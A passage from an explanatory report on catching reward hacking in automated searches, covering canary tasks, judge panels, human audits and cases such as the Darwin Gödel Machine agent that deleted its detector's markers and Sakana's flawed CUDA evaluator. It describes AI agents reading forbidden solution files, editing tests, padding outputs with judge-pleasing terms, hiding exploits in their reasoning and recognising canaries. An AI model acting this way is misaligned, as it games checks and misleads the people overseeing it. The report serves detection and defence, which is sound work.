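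A high score is more suspicious on a larger public test. By luck alone, the best of 1,000 honest variants would score about 85% on the smallest version, which has 20 items, and about 51% on the largest, which has 20,000. A score of 60% is therefore unremarkable on the smallest version, but an honest variant would almost never reach it on the largest.

### Forbidden shortcuts

CheatBench's planted clues belong to the third type of canary, a task that can be solved honestly but also contains a way to cheat. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) requires that the designer of such a task choose the shortcuts in advance and that a program be able to detect their use with certainty.

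Roth and colleagues applied this method to 89 command-line tasks. They added a folder named "admin" that contained the solution and the tests, and a program that logged every attempt to read or change those files. With no warning in the prompt, five agents opened the files in 23% to 48% of runs. A general request to avoid unintended solutions lowered the rate for four agents, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate rose from 47.7% to 59.8%. When the prompt told agents not to read the folder's contents, three never did, but Gemini still did in 16.3% of runs.

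Every hit in this test means that an agent did open a planted file, but the log doesn't show why. The note in the folder describes the files and doesn't expressly forbid reading them. An agent that searched every file for a particular word would also open these. In one run without a warning, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, told the user what it had done and offered to start again without them.

Even a clear ban can be open to interpretation. After being told not to read the folder's contents, the model GLM-5.2 reasoned that it might still be allowed to run the solution file. In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) used a CheatBench task with a competitor's file as bait and found the instructions ambiguous about whether an agent could open it.

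### When changing a test is helpful

It may seem unfair to count editing a test as cheating, since programmers often correct faulty tests. In experiments by Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues, the open model Qwen3.6-27B edited impossible tests on the grounds that they contained a typo. That was arguably true, since the benchmark's designers had put the errors there.

The objection is weaker because ImpossibleBench told agents to leave the tests alone and report any problem. *EPISTEME* (2026) also treats reporting the faulty test as the right response, and it counts disclosed cheating separately. The objection also doesn't excuse an agent that leaves the faulty test alone but makes its program return a wrong answer for just that test's input, which gives the user a worse program than an honest attempt would have produced.

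But the objection does limit what a hit shows about the rest of a variant's work. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) found in *EvilGenie* that nine of their 154 programming problems had tests that rejected valid answers or broke the problem's own rules. OpenAI's Codex wrote answers to specific tests into its program on four of those nine problems, but on only one of the 145 sound ones. Claude Code did so on three of the nine and three of the 145. Nine problems are too few for a precise comparison, but the difference is large. A variant that trips an impossible canary may therefore behave honestly when its tests are sound.

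Gabor and colleagues also saw Google's Gemini delete the testing program after solving a problem correctly, apparently because it had learned in training to tidy up its own files. A detector that looks only for changed test files would flag this case.

A variant that can edit its tests can raise its own score, and selection will favour that ability even if the first edit was well meant. An agent's access therefore matters more to the operators of a search loop than its motive. They can remove much of the ambiguity about motive by making the tests read-only and giving agents a way to report errors.

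### How many alarms are real

Suppose an exploit trips each canary independently with probability 0.2. The chance that it escapes all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or 11%, so the set catches it 89% of the time. Fourteen canaries would catch it 96% of the time.

Ten copies of the same canary would do much worse, because a variant that never looks for answer files will miss all ten. The value of 0.2 is only an assumption. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* lists the effectiveness of such canaries among the questions the group wants to test.

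False alarms matter because exploits may be rare. If ten of 10,000 variants have an exploit, ten canaries should catch about nine of them. If the whole set of canaries has a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it will also flag about ten of the 9,990 honest variants, so roughly half the alarms will be real. If instead each of the ten canaries has that rate, there will be about 99 false alarms.

| Rule for raising an alarm | Exploiting variants caught, out of 10 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
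|---|---|---|---|
| Any of ten canaries, 0.1% false alarms for the whole set | 8.9 | 10 | 47% |
| Any of ten canaries, 0.1% false alarms for each | 8.9 | 99 | 8% |
| At least two of ten canaries, 0.1% false alarms for each | 6.2 | 0.4 | 93% |

Requiring two hits removes almost all the false alarms but misses nearly three more of the ten exploiting variants. People have to investigate the alarms, and 19 are much easier to handle than 108. The benefit is smaller if false alarms share a cause, such as a bug in the evaluator that trips several canaries at once.

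### Alarm or filter

When a variant passes a canary task, the operators can stop the search, find out how it passed and remove the opportunity, for instance by deleting stored answers. They could also let the program silently discard the variant and carry on. This is faster, but the canary then becomes part of the selection process.

Suppose half of the exploiting variants read answer files and trip the canaries 89% of the time, while the other half flatter the judge and trip them 10% of the time. If the program discards every variant that trips a canary, the flatterers make up about 89% of the remaining exploiters after one round and 99% after two. The filter removes many bad variants, but the canaries rarely catch the ones that remain. As the number of alarms falls, the operators may wrongly conclude that cheating has become rare.

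Some developers have reason to accept this drawback. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes a monitor that lowers a coding agent's reward during training when a run matches a known pattern of shortcut-taking. Investigating every such run by hand would probably be impractical, and the penalty should discourage the known shortcuts. But a model can avoid the penalty either by working honestly or by finding a shortcut that matches none of the known patterns. A reasonable compromise is to use some detectors as filters and keep others, built differently, only as alarms.

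### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a search that defeated a detector that supplied its score. In this system, coding agents rewrite their own code. Working versions join an archive, and the search picks parents for new versions from that archive.

In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to fix a fault in which the underlying AI model wrote out a tool command and an invented result as plain text. It might report, for example, that all tests had passed when it hadn't run any. They had the agent's software record special markers whenever a tool really ran, so markers in the model's own text meant that it was imitating a tool call. They hid the functions that checked for this because they saw more cheating when the agents could read them. But the agent could still edit the code that wrote the markers, which was part of its own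 software.

The search ran for 150 rounds and scored each agent on three programming tasks. One agent reached the maximum score of 2.0 after only two changes in its line of descent. Its code showed that the latest change had removed the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone, so the detector had nothing to find even though the problem remained. The agent still recorded its tool use, but in a new "structured format", so the change could pass for ordinary tidying. The second-best agent, with a score of 1.67, had reduced the problem without cheating. A search that kept only the top scorer would have discarded this second agent, just as AIDE discarded the genuine compiler.

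Hiding the checking functions wasn't enough, because the agent controlled the information they relied on. A safer system would write the markers from outside the agent and treat their absence as a fault. It would also have a second detector that didn't affect the score, so a perfect result could still raise an alarm.

### If models recognise the canary

A canary is much less useful if a model recognises it, behaves well on that task and cheats elsewhere. Phan and colleagues avoided explicit bans in CheatBench partly because a ban signals that someone may be checking. The low cheating rates that Roth and colleagues found under explicit bans could therefore reflect obedience, suspicion of a test or both. After only a vague warning, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote that it would avoid "leaked labels". A log of opened files can't show whether the model would have been as careful in a setting that looked less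 like a test.

If variants can recognise canaries, a variant that trips none is less likely to be honest than the result suggests, but one that trips a canary still needs an explanation. If recognition lowers an exploiting variant's chance of tripping each canary from 20% to 5%, ten canaries catch only 40% of such variants instead of 89%. Recognition also makes it riskier to silently filter out variants that trip canaries, because the search would then favour variants that recognise the canaries.

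Some canaries are easier for an agent to recognise than others. A folder full of solutions is conspicuous, and ImpossibleBench's agents can see the contradictory tests. Wahi's contract looks ordinary, and only its reference answer is strange. An agent that opened the answer file could still notice that the answer is absurd and not copy it. Wahi acknowledges this weakness but hasn't seen an agent exploit it.

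A plausible wrong answer would be harder to spot. The mail-order shop could take 20 delivery emails, list them as refunds in the answer file, and leave them out of the visible score. If an honest variant mistakes 15% of such emails for refunds, it will match about three of the 20 false labels, while a variant that copies the file will match all of them. If the mistakes are independent, an alarm set at 12 matches would go off for about one honest variant in 200,000. Real mistakes tend to cluster on confusing emails, so the shop should choose clear ones and check how many false labels its original prompt matches before the search begins.

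## Using several different judges

Canary tasks can expose a variant that steals answers or takes a forbidden shortcut, but a variant can also raise its score just by using words that its judge scores highly. Developers rely on judges when no program can check the work, as with a summary or a contract review. The judge receives the task, the variant's output, a marking rubric and sometimes a reference answer. It returns a score, a pass or fail, or a choice between two outputs. Judges can catch some things that secret tests miss, such as the programs in the EvilGenie experiments that cheated but gave the right outputs. But judges also score some outputs higher for reasons that have little to do with quality, and a panel protects against these biases only if its members don't share them.

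### A prompt full of favoured terms

One prompt in Wahi's production system is a good example. Its pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0% with no gain in finding defects. The system checked contract clauses against a policy. For each clause, it had to decide whether there was a violation, quote the offending words and explain the problem. A program could compare the decision and the quotation with a human reviewer's, but a judge had to decide whether the two explanations meant the same thing.

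That judge gave too much weight to certain standard terms. It once failed a correct explanation because a standard phrase was missing. The search found this weakness without any hint and rewrote the prompt so that every explanation began with a fixed preamble full of the favoured terms.

Rewriting the judge's rubric did little to help when Wahi tried it on another task, rating the quality of code. The judge's exact agreement with the reference ratings started at 46.3% and was the same or lower after each of four rewrites. Having the judge give its reasons before its score, with the rubric unchanged, raised agreement, but only from 42.6% to 51.9%.

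### Combining verdicts

Suppose the mail-order shop also has a model write replies to customers, and three judges mark each reply out of 10. A decent reply gets 6 from all three. A worse reply deserves 5 but contains a phrase that earns 10 from any judge that favours it.

The shop could compare the replies by their average mark, or by a majority vote in which each judge votes for the reply it marked higher. It could also compare their minimum marks, or use a veto, which rejects a reply if any judge marks it below some level, say 6. The table shows which reply wins under each rule.

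| Judges that favour the phrase | Average | Majority | Minimum or veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of three | Worse reply (6.7 to 6) | Decent reply | Decent reply |
| Two of three | Worse reply (8.3 to 6) | Worse reply | Decent reply |
| All three | Worse reply (10 to 6) | Worse reply | Worse reply |

Taking the minimum score or giving each judge a veto works if even one judge doesn't favour the phrase, but it lets any judge reject good work. If nine judges each wrongly reject 5% of good replies, and their mistakes are independent, a panel with vetoes will reject 37% of them. If the minimum score is used, one judge with a faulty rubric could steer the whole search.

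When all three judges favour the phrase, every rule picks the worse reply. The choice of rule therefore matters less than whether the judges make different mistakes.

### How many judges a panel is worth

Averaging reduces random error because the judges' mistakes partly cancel, but shared mistakes don't cancel. The error correlation, ρ, measures how strongly two judges tend to be wrong on the same items. It is 0 if their mistakes are unrelated and 1 if they always err together. If each judge's error has variance σ², the average of n judges has an error variance of σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n, compared with σ²/n for independent judges. The panel is therefore worth

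n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Nine judges with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.8. Adding more judges with the same correlation can never raise the figure above 1/ρ, which is 2 in this case.

Researchers measure the correlation by giving judges items with known answers and recording which ones each judge gets wrong. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and used the most common choice among 100 people as the reference answer. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked judges which of two chatbot answers was better. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 judge configurations to check product data for online shops.

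| Study | Panel | Judges | Error correlation | Worth in independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues | Five small open models, two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues | Six leading models and five small ones | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |
| Kohli | Models from seven families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
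| *SynthAVE* | Several model families | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |

The three leading models in the second row come from different companies, and each chose the better answer 91% to 93% of the time. If their mistakes were independent, a majority vote would be right about 98% of the time. It was right 93.3% of the time, hardly better than the models individually.

Unanimous verdicts are also weaker evidence than they seem. Kohli's nine judges all agreed on 319 questions, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong. With independent judges, the figure would have been about 0.02%. Some of the questions had divided the 100 people, so a few of the "wrong" answers may be defensible. But even on questions where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.7 independent ones.

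The same problem affects comparisons between two variants. If ten judges each mark the same 100 outputs, their 1,000 votes are not 1,000 separate pieces of evidence. On one type of task, Hossain and colleagues found that treating votes as separate made a difference look statistically significant in 28% of samples where a test that counted each item only once did not.

### Choosing judges that differ

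Using judges from different companies helps less than hoped. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. Kohli found a much smaller difference, and in each of the three most similar pairs, the two judges came from different companies. Among the leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested, having the same maker made almost no difference.

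Mixing strong and weak models lowered the correlation, which was only 0.07 between a leading model and a small one. But independence alone doesn't make a judge useful, since a judge that tossed a coin would make mistakes unrelated to anyone else's and add no information. The mixed panel of eleven was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges by the formula, yet its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, less often than the three leading models alone. On a second dataset, about the safety of answers, the mixed panel did better than those three, at 71.3% against 68.0%.

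A panel can do worse than its best member. On one of Kohli's datasets, the best judge was right 84.2% of the time and the panel 77.7%. Giving more weight to the more accurate judges barely helped. In *SynthAVE*, by contrast, the panel beat every individual judge. Developers can't know in advance whether a panel will beat its best judge, and they need some trusted answers to identify that judge.

In *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels*, Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026) add a judge only if it improves the panel's predictions on a small labelled set. They drop judges that duplicate others and use specialist judges only for the cases where they help. On a set of tricky comparisons, this method was right 73.3% of the time with about 3.5 judges per item, compared with 66.9% for a panel of all seven. On scoring summaries, the full panel's squared error was a third higher than the best single judge's.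 On hard mathematics problems, though, using every judge gave the lowest error.

All these correlations come from ordinary outputs, but a search tends to favor variants that fool most of the panel over those that fool only one judge. The judges' errors on the surviving variants are therefore probably more alike than the published figures suggest. A low correlation can also be misleading. In experiments with artificial errors, Hossain and colleagues found that when the errors were concentrated in a few judges, the measured correlation could fall even as the majority vote became less reliable.

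### Whether a second judge would have shared the preference

Wahi can't say whether a different judge would have resisted the preamble, because all the judges in the system came from one model family. The preference may have come partly from the judge's task, which was to compare each explanation with a human reviewer's. Any judge with the same instruction and reference text might reward the same terms. A second judge with a different job, such as checking whether the explanation fits the quoted clause, would probably have been a better safeguard than another company's model with the same rubric.

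In *Chain-of-Models*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) tested whether a second model could correct a biased first one. They gave Qwen2.5-72B questions with a misleading cue, such as a remark that experts recommend a particular wrong answer. A second model, not warned about bias, then read Qwen's reasoning and gave the final answer.

The result depended on both the second model and the cue. When the user stated a mistaken opinion, Qwen2.5-72B alone was right 65.5% of the time. Adding GLM-5 as a second model raised accuracy to 89.0%, but with GPT-4o it was 64.0%. When the cue was an expert's recommendation, GPT-4o raised accuracy from 66.5% to 82.8%, while Kimi-K2.5 lowered it to 50.0%. Kimi-K2.5 alone had scored 82.0% on the same kind of question, so a model that resists a bias may still fail to correct it in another model's reasoning.

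Wang and colleagues therefore did better by choosing the second model according to the type of bias. Their method reached 88.4% overall, compared with 82.4% for the best fixed choice, but it only works if the type of bias is already known. People running a search usually don't know that until they have found the exploit.

Researchers found the same limit in 2023 with reward models, which learn from people's preferences and score a language model's outputs during training. Thomas Coste and colleagues found that language models exploited ensembles of reward models less than single ones, especially when the ensemble used a cautious rule such as taking the lowest score. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles worked better when their members were trained separately from the start than when they differed only in the final stage of training. But the ensembles didn't remove errors that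 all their members shared. If every reward model favoured answers written as lists, for instance, the language model still learned to write more lists.

### Good agreement but poor selection

A judge's agreement with trusted scores across a large set of outputs can be a poor guide to whether it will select the right output, though developers often check judges this way. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. The judge's scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores, a level many developers would accept.

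But when the judge had to pick the best of four answers to each prompt, it achieved only 21% of the possible gain over choosing at random, where 100% would mean always picking the best answer. It picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for a random choice.

Much of the agreement between the judge and the reference scores came from differences between prompts. Some prompts get poor answers from every model, and both sets of scores reflect this. That raises the overall correlation but doesn't help to choose between answers to the same prompt, where the correlation was only 0.27. The judge also used only about 20 values, though it could give any score from 0 to 100, so two answers to the same prompt tied about two-thirds of the time.

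Asking the judge to compare two answers directly worked much better than having it score each one separately. On 7,000 pairs, ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%, and the share of the possible gain achieved rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. The judge could evidently detect many differences that didn't show up in its separate scores. But choosing between two answers is easier than choosing from four, and 500 of the pairs included a deliberately bad answer. Landesberg also found that direct comparison didn't always help in stricter tests with four candidates.

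Direct comparison also takes more work in a search loop. Comparing every pair of the shop's 50 variants would take 1,225 judgments per task, while scoring each variant separately takes 50. Comparing each new variant only with the current best would avoid most of the extra work.

These results apply directly to a system that generates several answers to one question and keeps the best. They matter less for a loop that averages a variant's scores over hundreds of tasks, because random misjudgements tend to cancel out. But averaging doesn't remove the effect of a judge's preference for certain words, since a variant can use them in every task.

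Judges also miss specific faults. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) built a benchmark from work by AI research agents, planting a single error in a copy of each item and having two annotators check the result. A judge passed if it scored the original higher than the faulty copy, so a tie counted as a failure. Among 14 models, the best pass rates in the three main categories were 45.7% for errors in reasoning, 54.5% for errors in using tools and 47.5% for errors in the final report.

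The researchers deliberately made the errors small, so judges may do better when the candidates differ more. But late in a search, most surviving variants are similar and may differ only in small faults. Choosing from a large group is also riskier than comparing a pair, because one faulty candidate with a high enough score can displace the sound one. Adding judges helps only if some of them notice faults that the others miss.

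### Replacing the judge during the search

Operators could also change judges during the search, so that variants have less time to adapt to any one of them. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this and also improves the judges. As in the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agents in this search rewrite their own code.

The search runs in periods. During each period, one frozen judge scores every agent, so the scores are comparable. Meanwhile, the search develops rival judges and tests them on trusted data, such as papers with known accept or reject decisions. At the end of the period, a rival replaces the current judge only if it does better on the trusted data. The program then deletes every score that depended on the old judge and rescores old agents only when the search returns to them.

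In a version of the experiment where the judge never changed, the agent that wrote scientific papers eventually got all 75 of its test papers accepted. That judge matched the trusted decisions only 78% of the time, so the perfect acceptance rate is weak evidence of the papers' quality. When the system could replace its judges, they matched the trusted decisions 91% to 95% of the time. But the search had selected these judges for their results on the same trusted papers, so luck and overfitting probably account for some of the improvement.

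The system can also use a judge's past mistakes to test its successors. A judge from a search with fixed evaluators accepted AI-written papers 1.42 to 1.91 times as often as human ones. Iacob and colleagues therefore collected the AI-written papers that each replaced judge had accepted, and rewarded new judges for rejecting them. The resulting judge accepted 29% to 31% of AI-written papers and 32% of human ones. But half of the human papers had actually been accepted, so the judge was too harsh on them. Its accuracy was 80%, compared with 88% for the more lenient judge. Nobody checked whether the AI-written papers deserved rejection.

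The agents' results are mixed:

- **Papers.** At a similar search cost, four AI reviewers accepted 38.8% of the new system's papers and 21.8% of those from a search with a fixed judge. One of the four reviewers came from the new system, but without it the gap is about the same (42.0% against 25.7%). No human reviewers read the papers.
- **Programs.** The best coding agent passed 82.1% of the held-out tasks, compared with 75.0% for the fixed-evaluator search. There were only 28 tasks, so the difference is two tasks.
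- **Proofs.** The best agent averaged 4.33 marks out of 7, and a system designed by people averaged 4.07. Without the marks from the new system's own grader, the averages were 4.03 and 4.08.

Replacing the judge clearly stopped the search from settling on one lenient reviewer. The evidence that it produced better work is weaker, because only other AI judges assessed the largest gain.

The method also needs trusted data about judging. This is easier to get than trusted data about the agents' own work, because old papers have known decisions even though new ones don't. But some tasks have no reliable decisions of any kind, and the search then can't distinguish a better judge from a more lenient one. Promoting the rival that agrees most with the current judge keeps that judge's errors, and promoting the rival that gives agents the highest scores rewards leniency.

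Operators in that position could still rotate through a fixed set of judges on a schedule. A variant that scored well with only one judge would lose its advantage at the next change, but a preference shared by all the judges would still affect which variants were selected. Paying people to judge a small sample is more reliable, although people make mistakes too.

### Limiting what a judge can overrule

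A weak judge does less harm if it has less power. In *When the Judge Should Not Decide*, Zhang, Goel and Ahmad (2026) kept the judge and the candidate answers the same and changed only the rule for using the judge's opinion. The task was to answer questions from supplied documents. By default, their system returned the most common candidate answer. The judge could replace it only if the judge's preferred answer appeared word for word in the documents and the most common answer did not. If neither appeared, the system could return a newly derived answer that did.

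On 300 questions, the most common answer was right 46 times, the judge's free choice 47 times, and the restricted rule 52 times. In a smaller test of 30 questions, the most common answer was right six times and the judge's free choice three times. These differences amount to a few questions, and the restricted rule also benefited from the newly derived answers. The rule rejects correct answers worded differently from the documents and can accept wrong answers that appear in them.

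Zhang and colleagues also report a gain on arithmetic problems, from 55.8% to 58.2%. That gain is weak evidence about limiting judges, because when the system had a separately derived and checked answer, it used that answer without involving the judge.

A search loop could use a similar rule. The shop might keep its current prompt for writing replies unless the judges prefer a new one and a program confirms that the refund amounts in the new replies match the order records. A flattering phrase could still sway the judges, but the shop wouldn't adopt a prompt whose replies stated the wrong refunds.

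Wahi's system follows this principle. An AI judge reviews each proposed change to a prompt, but it can't approve a change that has failed a mechanical check. The system then tests the new prompt and restores the old one if the pass rate falls. This test was necessary because the judge had approved all six changes that the system later reversed for lowering the pass rate, including one that cut it from 88.9% to 33.3%.

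The preamble of favoured terms would be much harder to stop this way. It broke no rule, and it raised the pass rate because a judge supplied that score too. A better check would require improvement in deciding which clauses violated the policy, since a program compared those decisions directly with the human reviewers' decisions.

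## Human audits of the top-ranked candidates

Anyone who read a dozen explanations from Wahi's winning prompt would probably have noticed that they all began with the same preamble. A person can spot a fault that nobody thought to test for, which is why human audits come last, after the automatic checks. But people can read only a few of the variants a search produces, so how well an audit works depends heavily on which ones they choose. An audit also fails if the auditor sees a fault and doesn't recognise it.

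### The steps of an audit

Suppose the mail-order shop's search has scored 1,000 rewordings of its sorting prompt, and a member of staff has time to audit some of them. A thorough audit could go like this:

1. Choose the variants, some from the top of the ranking and some at random, and save copies of them.
2. Read each variant's answers to some of the emails, without knowing its score.
3. Read the prompt itself, or the code if the variant is a program.
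4. Read the record of the run, which lists the files the variant opened, the commands it ran and any reasoning the model wrote down.
5. Run the variant again on emails from a different source.
6. Decide whether the variant is sound, honestly faulty or an exploit, and write down any remaining doubts.
7. If there is an exploit, repair the evaluator and check the variant's relatives.

Steps 2 to 5 can catch different problems. SpecBench's "compiler" gave almost perfect output on the visible tests, but a glance at its code would have shown that it was a lookup table. In Gallego's search for a faster sum-checking program, the clearest evidence is in the record of the fourth round, where the model wrote that it was speeding up "the benchmark case". The multiplication program from the same study looked clean in both its code and its record, so only a run on a new setting exposed it.

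Records can also leave out the exploit. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, trained four open models on programming problems with a test program that the models could trick. In their written reasoning, two of the models hid nearly all their exploits or presented them as legitimate. The other two did so about 30% of the time.

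Auditors need a clear standard, because odd-looking code may be harmless. Hu and colleagues counted a program as an exploit only if it contained a known trick, passed the normal test program and failed a stricter one that the trick couldn't affect. Neither the trick nor the failure is enough by itself, because a program might never run the trick or might fail for an unrelated reason. Auditors can often apply a similar standard by removing the suspicious part and running the variant again.

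Auditors' doubts are worth recording separately from their verdicts. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, a study from November 2026, gave AI reviewers software repairs that looked right but were wrong. At its high effort setting, Claude Haiku 5.5 accepted 28 wrong repairs, and in 16 of those reviews it had named the defect. It may have wrongly judged that the task didn't require the faulty behaviour to work. A human auditor could make the same mistake, and a colleague who read the recorded doubt could correct it.

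### Random audits and audits of the top

The formula for the chance that a search finds at least one exploit also gives the chance that random audits include at least one faulty variant. If a fault affects 1% of the variants, 50 audits have only a 40% chance of including an affected variant. If all 50 audits are clean, the operators can be 95% confident only that the fault affects less than about 6% of variants, which could still be nearly 60 of the shop's 1,000. The table also shows what happens if auditors recognise only half the faults they see.

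| Random audits | Chance of finding a 1% fault | Same, if auditors recognise half | Upper limit on the fault's rate if all audits are clean | Same, if auditors recognise half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 5% | 26% | 52% |
| 50 | 40% | 22% | 6% | 12% |
| 100 | 63% | 39% | 3% | 6% |
| 300 | 95% | 78% | 1% | 2% |

Auditing the top-ranked candidates is far more efficient than auditing at random for finding exploits that raise the score a lot. Suppose ten of the 1,000 rewordings include an instruction to read the last line first. These score about 80%, while the luckiest rewording without it scores about 77%. An auditor who reads the top ten prompts will find the instruction in nearly all of them, whereas ten random audits would have about a 10% chance of finding it at all.

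Auditing the top ten would reveal much less about a fault that doesn't affect the score. Suppose some rewordings make the model file every Spanish email under "everything else", and the 500 test emails are all in English. Those rewordings will be scattered through the ranking, so an audit of the top 50 is no more likely to find one than an audit of 50 chosen at random. Auditing only the top candidates also misses exploits the model tried without success, which is why METR's staff found more of o3's cheating once they read every run.

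Flaws can matter even in a variant that nobody plans to use, because some searches, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, keep an archive and may return to a low-scoring variant later. Failed exploits also give the operators some warning, since a small change could make the next attempt work.

A search programme therefore needs to audit both its top-ranked variants and a random sample of the rest. Suppose the shop audits the top 20 rewordings and a random 30 of the other 980, and finds the exploit in ten of the top 20 but in none of the 30. The first result is urgent because it shows that the ranking is unreliable. From the second, the shop can conclude with 95% confidence that the exploit affects fewer than about 93 of the 980, which is a rather weak bound.

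If the developer will use only the winner, it makes sense to audit mostly the top-ranked candidates. The developer should still choose top candidates from different families, because an auditor who reviews ten descendants of the same parent may just see the same instruction ten times.

### How often people miss the fault

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) is the best-known evidence that people can be misled in this way. Wen and colleagues compared a model before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers people approve of. They tested it on answering questions about long passages and writing programs. A computer can check the answers to both tasks, so the researchers could tell when people were wrong. They recruited evaluators from universities and a freelancing site and gave them three to ten minutes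 per answer.

After training, evaluators approved more of the model's answers, but the answers were not correct more often. The evaluators' false positive rate, the share of wrong answers they accepted as right, rose by 24.1 percentage points on the questions and 18.3 on the programs. For a fair comparison, Wen and colleagues calculated this rate only on items that the model got wrong both before and after training. The wrong answers had become more convincing, although nobody had asked the model to deceive.

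We can't infer from those figures how well a careful auditor would do with a current model. The evaluators had only a few minutes, and an auditor who can run a program on new data doesn't have to rely on how convincing it looks. But many real reviews are probably no more careful than the ones in the experiment.

Two studies from 2026 suggest that people often don't look closely at the work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined between 54,000 and 162,000 accepted code changes per quarter in open-source AI projects. Someone other than the author had reviewed about 80% of the changes made without AI. The rate for AI-written changes was typically about 8 percentage points lower, and for "fleet operators", a group with much more automated work, it fell below 30%. Reviewers also wrote fewer comments per thousand lines than before, on every type of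 change. The paper suggests they may have been paying less attention, though cleaner code would also attract fewer comments.

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals. Several were impressed that AI reviewers had read a paper's code. One said a human reviewer wouldn't have opened the raw code to find a problem that, if real, would make the paper's core data wrong. Another doesn't regularly read code when reviewing because it takes too long. Even when assessing the AI's claims, one scientist hadn't read all the code and so couldn't be certain, and another had used Claude Code to check. An AI used this way may have the same blind spots as the AI reviewer it is checking.

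Neither set of results shows what share of faults people catch when they look. Operators can measure this for their own auditors by mixing variants that have known exploits into the audit queue. If the auditors catch 12 of 20, their detection rate is about 60%, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. At a rate of 60%, fifty clean random audits would put the upper bound on the fault's frequency at about 10% of variants, rather than the 6% it would be if auditors caught every case.

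### Why the winners can be harder to judge

Auditors' detection rate on ordinary variants probably overstates their detection rate on the top-ranked ones, because the search and its automatic checks have already removed many of the obvious faults. Suppose 80 variants have obvious exploits, which auditors catch 90% of the time, and 20 have subtle ones, which they catch 30% of the time. The auditors would catch 78% of all 100. Now suppose the automatic checks remove 76 of the variants with obvious exploits and four of those with subtle ones. Of the 20 that remain, 16 have subtle exploits, so the same auditors would catch only 42%.

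The problem is worse if approval is part of the score. A search that keeps whatever a person or an AI judge likes will tend to keep convincing mistakes, much as training did in the experiment by Wen and colleagues. A secret test doesn't have this weakness, because a program's comments can't make it run faster or give the right answer.

Justifications for an exploit can also become more persuasive as it spreads. In one experiment, Hu and colleagues set up chains in which each AI agent saw programs from the agent before it and then wrote its own. The exploit was a command that ended the tests early and reported success. As it passed down the chain, Gemini 3.1 Pro justified it more often and more persuasively. An auditor of a late descendant may therefore find a plausible comment beside the exploit that wasn't there when it first appeared.

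Winners are easier to judge in one respect, though, because their scores may be impossibly high. A program for a graphics chip can't run faster than the chip can do the necessary arithmetic and move the data. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) uses this limit to flag any program that appears to beat it by more than 10%. The rule caught few exploits, because most didn't make programs that fast. An AI reviewer that read the code found far more exploits.

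### Sakana's faulty evaluator

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a search that wrote faster programs for graphics chips. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) reports that the search produced a program at least as fast as the standard one for 186 of 250 benchmark tasks. The median speed-up on those tasks was 1.52 times, but for a few it was 50 times or more.

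Sakana audited its top programs by checking that they were accurate over a range of inputs and looking for code that was trivial or exploited the test. The researchers still missed a fault in how the evaluator handled memory, which let some programs avoid the correctness check. A Twitter user named main_horse found it by testing the published programs. Within days, outside analysts had failed to confirm the claimed speed-ups and the company had acknowledged the problem, according to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025).

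Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes a trick of this type in which the program does no work. The evaluator looks in memory for the program's output, finds a correct result left over from an earlier calculation, and passes the program. Testing more inputs doesn't help if leftover memory supplies the right answer each time. An auditor would have to read the code closely enough to see that it does nothing, or run it in an evaluator that clears the memory first.

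Sakana repaired the evaluator and amended the paper, which now says the exploit worked in a small percentage of cases. But even a few such cases can dominate a list of the fastest programs. Later that year, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, ran a newer search on 200 tasks from the same benchmark. The average speed-up was 3.13 times, but it fell to 1.49 when they left out tasks with exploitable flaws. Some programs had fake speed-ups of 50 to 120 times. The search was different, so these numbers don't correct the original claims, but they show how much a minority of flawed tasks can inflate an average.

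*Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* describes a later audit of Sakana's public archive of about 30,000 programs. For each of 59 tasks, an AI reviewer started with the fastest program that had passed Sakana's tests and worked down the list until it found an acceptable one. It examined 450 programs and rejected nearly 400 of them. It accepted programs for 52 tasks, with an average speed-up of only 1.13 times. Some of the rejected programs worked but relied entirely on existing library functions, which the audit excluded because it was about writing new code. The reviewer also didn't run the programs, so it may have misjudged some. Even so, an auditor who checked only the fastest program for each task would have missed most of the bad ones near the top.

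### Poolside's sudden improvement

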